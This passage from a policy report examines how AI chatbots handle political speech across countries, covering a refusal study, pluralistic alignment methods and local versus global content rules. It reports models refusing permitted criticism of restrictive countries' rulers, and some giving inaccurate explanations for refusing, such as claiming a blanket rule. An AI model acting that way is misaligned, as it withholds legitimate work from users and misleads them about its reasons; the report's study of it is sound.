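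| Opinions | 41% | 41% |
| Violent material | 94% | 92% |

The models refused more often when users wanted to criticise the rulers of restrictive countries, but they did not avoid those countries in general. After allowing for differences between models, countries and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries. The uncertainty range is wide, from 2.8 to 27, because the study covered only ten countries.

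Refusal rates also varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of requests for flyers and limericks for permissive countries and 59% for restrictive ones. It wrote a flyer against Donald Trump all five times and refused all five times for China's Xi Jinping, sometimes claiming that it makes no such material about any political leader. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast never refused these requests, and GPT-5.2 refused at nearly the same rate for both groups, so a company can evidently build a model without this gap.

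The Board could not establish why the gap exists. Models may have absorbed it from their training data, later training may have made them cautious, or companies may have restricted them on purpose. The models' own explanations are unreliable, including Gemini 3 Pro's citation of Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. Suzor, in *An Export We Don’t Want*, adds that careless testing by the companies could explain many of the effects. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate although it doesn't punish such criticism, so local law can't be the whole explanation.

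The flyer request described a protest taking place in the country concerned and did not indicate that the user was in Australia. Models may therefore have refused because a flyer could endanger a protester in Bangkok. They refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits that explanation. The Board warns about demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest against China or Saudi Arabia, but it did not test a request from such a user.

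A government's restrictions on speech can also affect chatbot users in other countries who speak its language. Didi Tang's Associated Press article *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study that American researchers published in *Nature* in May. When they asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it replied that China is not generally considered one. When they asked in Chinese, it replied that the answer depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that any government had tried to influence the models, but a state that controls its newspapers also shapes the text that models learn from. A Chinese speaker in Canada could therefore get answers that Chinese censors have indirectly affected.

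Neither study proves that a particular law changed a particular answer abroad, but both give higher levels of government a reason to require companies to confine each country's restrictions to that country. The Board also wants companies to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer and which country imposed it.

### Three ways for a model to serve different communities

If communities have different settings, somebody has to decide what a setting does. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three kinds of pluralism. Suppose a user asks whether the nation should be proud of its founders, and 70% of the population thinks it should.

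- An Overton pluralistic model sets out every reasonable view. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
- A steerable model answers from a view that somebody has chosen, such as that of a patriotic party or a particular church.
- A distributionally pluralistic model matches the population's spread of opinion, so it says yes in about 70% of conversations and no in the rest.

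Overton pluralism, in which a model presents the range of reasonable views, suits a community whose members disagree, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to train even a single small model to do this, so the largest companies need not be the only ones to offer it.

Steering an AI assistant lets a community get answers that reflect its own outlook, but someone must decide which outlooks to allow. Broad labels also encourage stereotypes, since an assistant told to answer as a Catholic may ignore how much Catholics disagree.

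Matching an AI's answers to the spread of views in a population is useful for simulating a survey. It works badly as a default for an assistant, because each user gets one answer at random, and common views crowd out rare ones even when the common view is harmful. Sorensen and colleagues also ask which population a general assistant like ChatGPT should match.

### Making the settings work

A company can apply different settings by location, through system instructions or with separate models.

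Under location rules, a company checks where the user is and applies local law. Social media companies already block some posts in one country while leaving them visible elsewhere. Location rules are the best way to stop restrictions from spreading, provided the company hasn't also built them into the model. But users can disguise their location, and a traveller or foreign resident gets the rules of a community they may not belong to.

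System instructions would let a school or a religious charity choose its own settings, but such instructions may not change the model's underlying values much. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PLURAL*. They turned answers to an international values survey into about 500,000 training examples from 20 countries, then trained versions of a small model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. These versions matched the countries' measured cultural profiles better than versions that only received instructions about the country. People in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the trained models' answers more typical of their country, though the researchers chose questions on which the models differed most.

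Separate regional models allow the fullest adaptation to local values, but they cost the most and need to be kept up to date. Even then, they may not reflect those values. Agarwal and colleagues note that some regional models handle the local language well but still reflect American values.

Companies have begun to combine these methods. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in February that OpenAI was adapting ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. Retraining from scratch would have cost too much, so the company planned to train an existing model further. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. The public would keep the global version, with restrictions where Emirati law requires them.

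On the same day, OpenAI set out limits on local versions in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). No version may enable persecution, mass surveillance or weapons of mass destruction. Localisation may change ChatGPT's language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts". When the law requires OpenAI to omit information from an answer, it will tell the user in that answer what kind of information it omitted. The promise about facts applies to products OpenAI offers directly to consumers, so it may not cover a version built for a government.

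### Local majorities and large companies

Local control can make life worse for local minorities, like the Muslims in Masley's mostly Catholic town. Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ content, where an AI might tell someone who asks about gay rights only that the request breaks the law. That answer is honest, but it doesn't help a teenager who needs the information.

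Defenders of local control can reply that subsidiarity gives higher levels of government the tasks that lower ones can't do well, and that protecting a minority from its neighbours is one of them. An international minimum standard could guarantee access to information about health, legal rights and personal safety, whatever the local default. The standard would protect people only as well as it was enforced, and enforcement is weak where a government rejects outside courts. But moving the whole decision to the international level isn't safer, since a hostile majority there would leave the minority no country with different rules.

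A separate rulebook for each country could also favour large companies. If each one costs $500,000 a year to follow, forty would cost $20 million. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, and all the revenue of one that takes in $20 million. Smaller companies might leave most countries, and users would have fewer assistants to choose from.

Governments can reduce this cost by exempting small services, as the "patriotic AI" law does, or by agreeing on a common technical format for local settings. A small company can also serve a single country and follow only its rules. A single global rulebook might not help small companies much, because large ones can afford to lobby over its contents. These arguments are stronger for settings that companies can switch on cheaply than for laws that require a separate model. They don't remove the uncertainty when two levels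 of government claim authority over the same rule, as in the federal dispute with Colorado.

### Evidence about the right level

The case for national defaults depends on whether people disagree mainly between countries or within them. In one country, 55% of people might want a favourable account of history by default, while in another of equal size 45% do. A single default for both countries would satisfy half of all users, and separate national defaults would satisfy 55%, which is hardly worth the trouble. If the figures were 90% and 10%, national defaults would satisfy 90%. Individual settings could satisfy more people in both cases.

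Research has found differences in people's views both between countries and within them. Agarwal and colleagues could tell which of five countries a person came from 89% of the time from their survey answers, compared with 20% by guessing. But *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which studied people's preferences among AI answers in five countries, found wide differences within each. Researchers would need to ask about particular rules, because people in a country might agree about child safety but be deeply split over their country's history.

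To measure spillover, researchers could send the same models the same requests before and after a country passes or repeals a speech law, and compare the change with that in similar countries whose laws stayed the same. They should vary the user's location, the language and the location of the protest separately. The country's neighbours would have little reason to interfere if answers changed only inside it, but the case for a higher-level rule would be much stronger if answers changed abroad too.

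Governments could also try different arrangements and compare them. *Positive Alignment* (2026) observes that few institutional arrangements for aligning AI have been tried at scale, and suggests using citizens' assemblies to map disagreements instead of forcing a global majority view on everyone. Two regions could hold assemblies on the same question, adopt different defaults, and record how many users changed them and how local minorities fared.

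Such evidence can show which level does a job better, but it can't settle a claim to self-determination. A small nation may want to decide how assistants present its language and history even if an international body would do so more accurately. Its claim is strongest when the rule affects only its own people and those who disagree can still change the setting.
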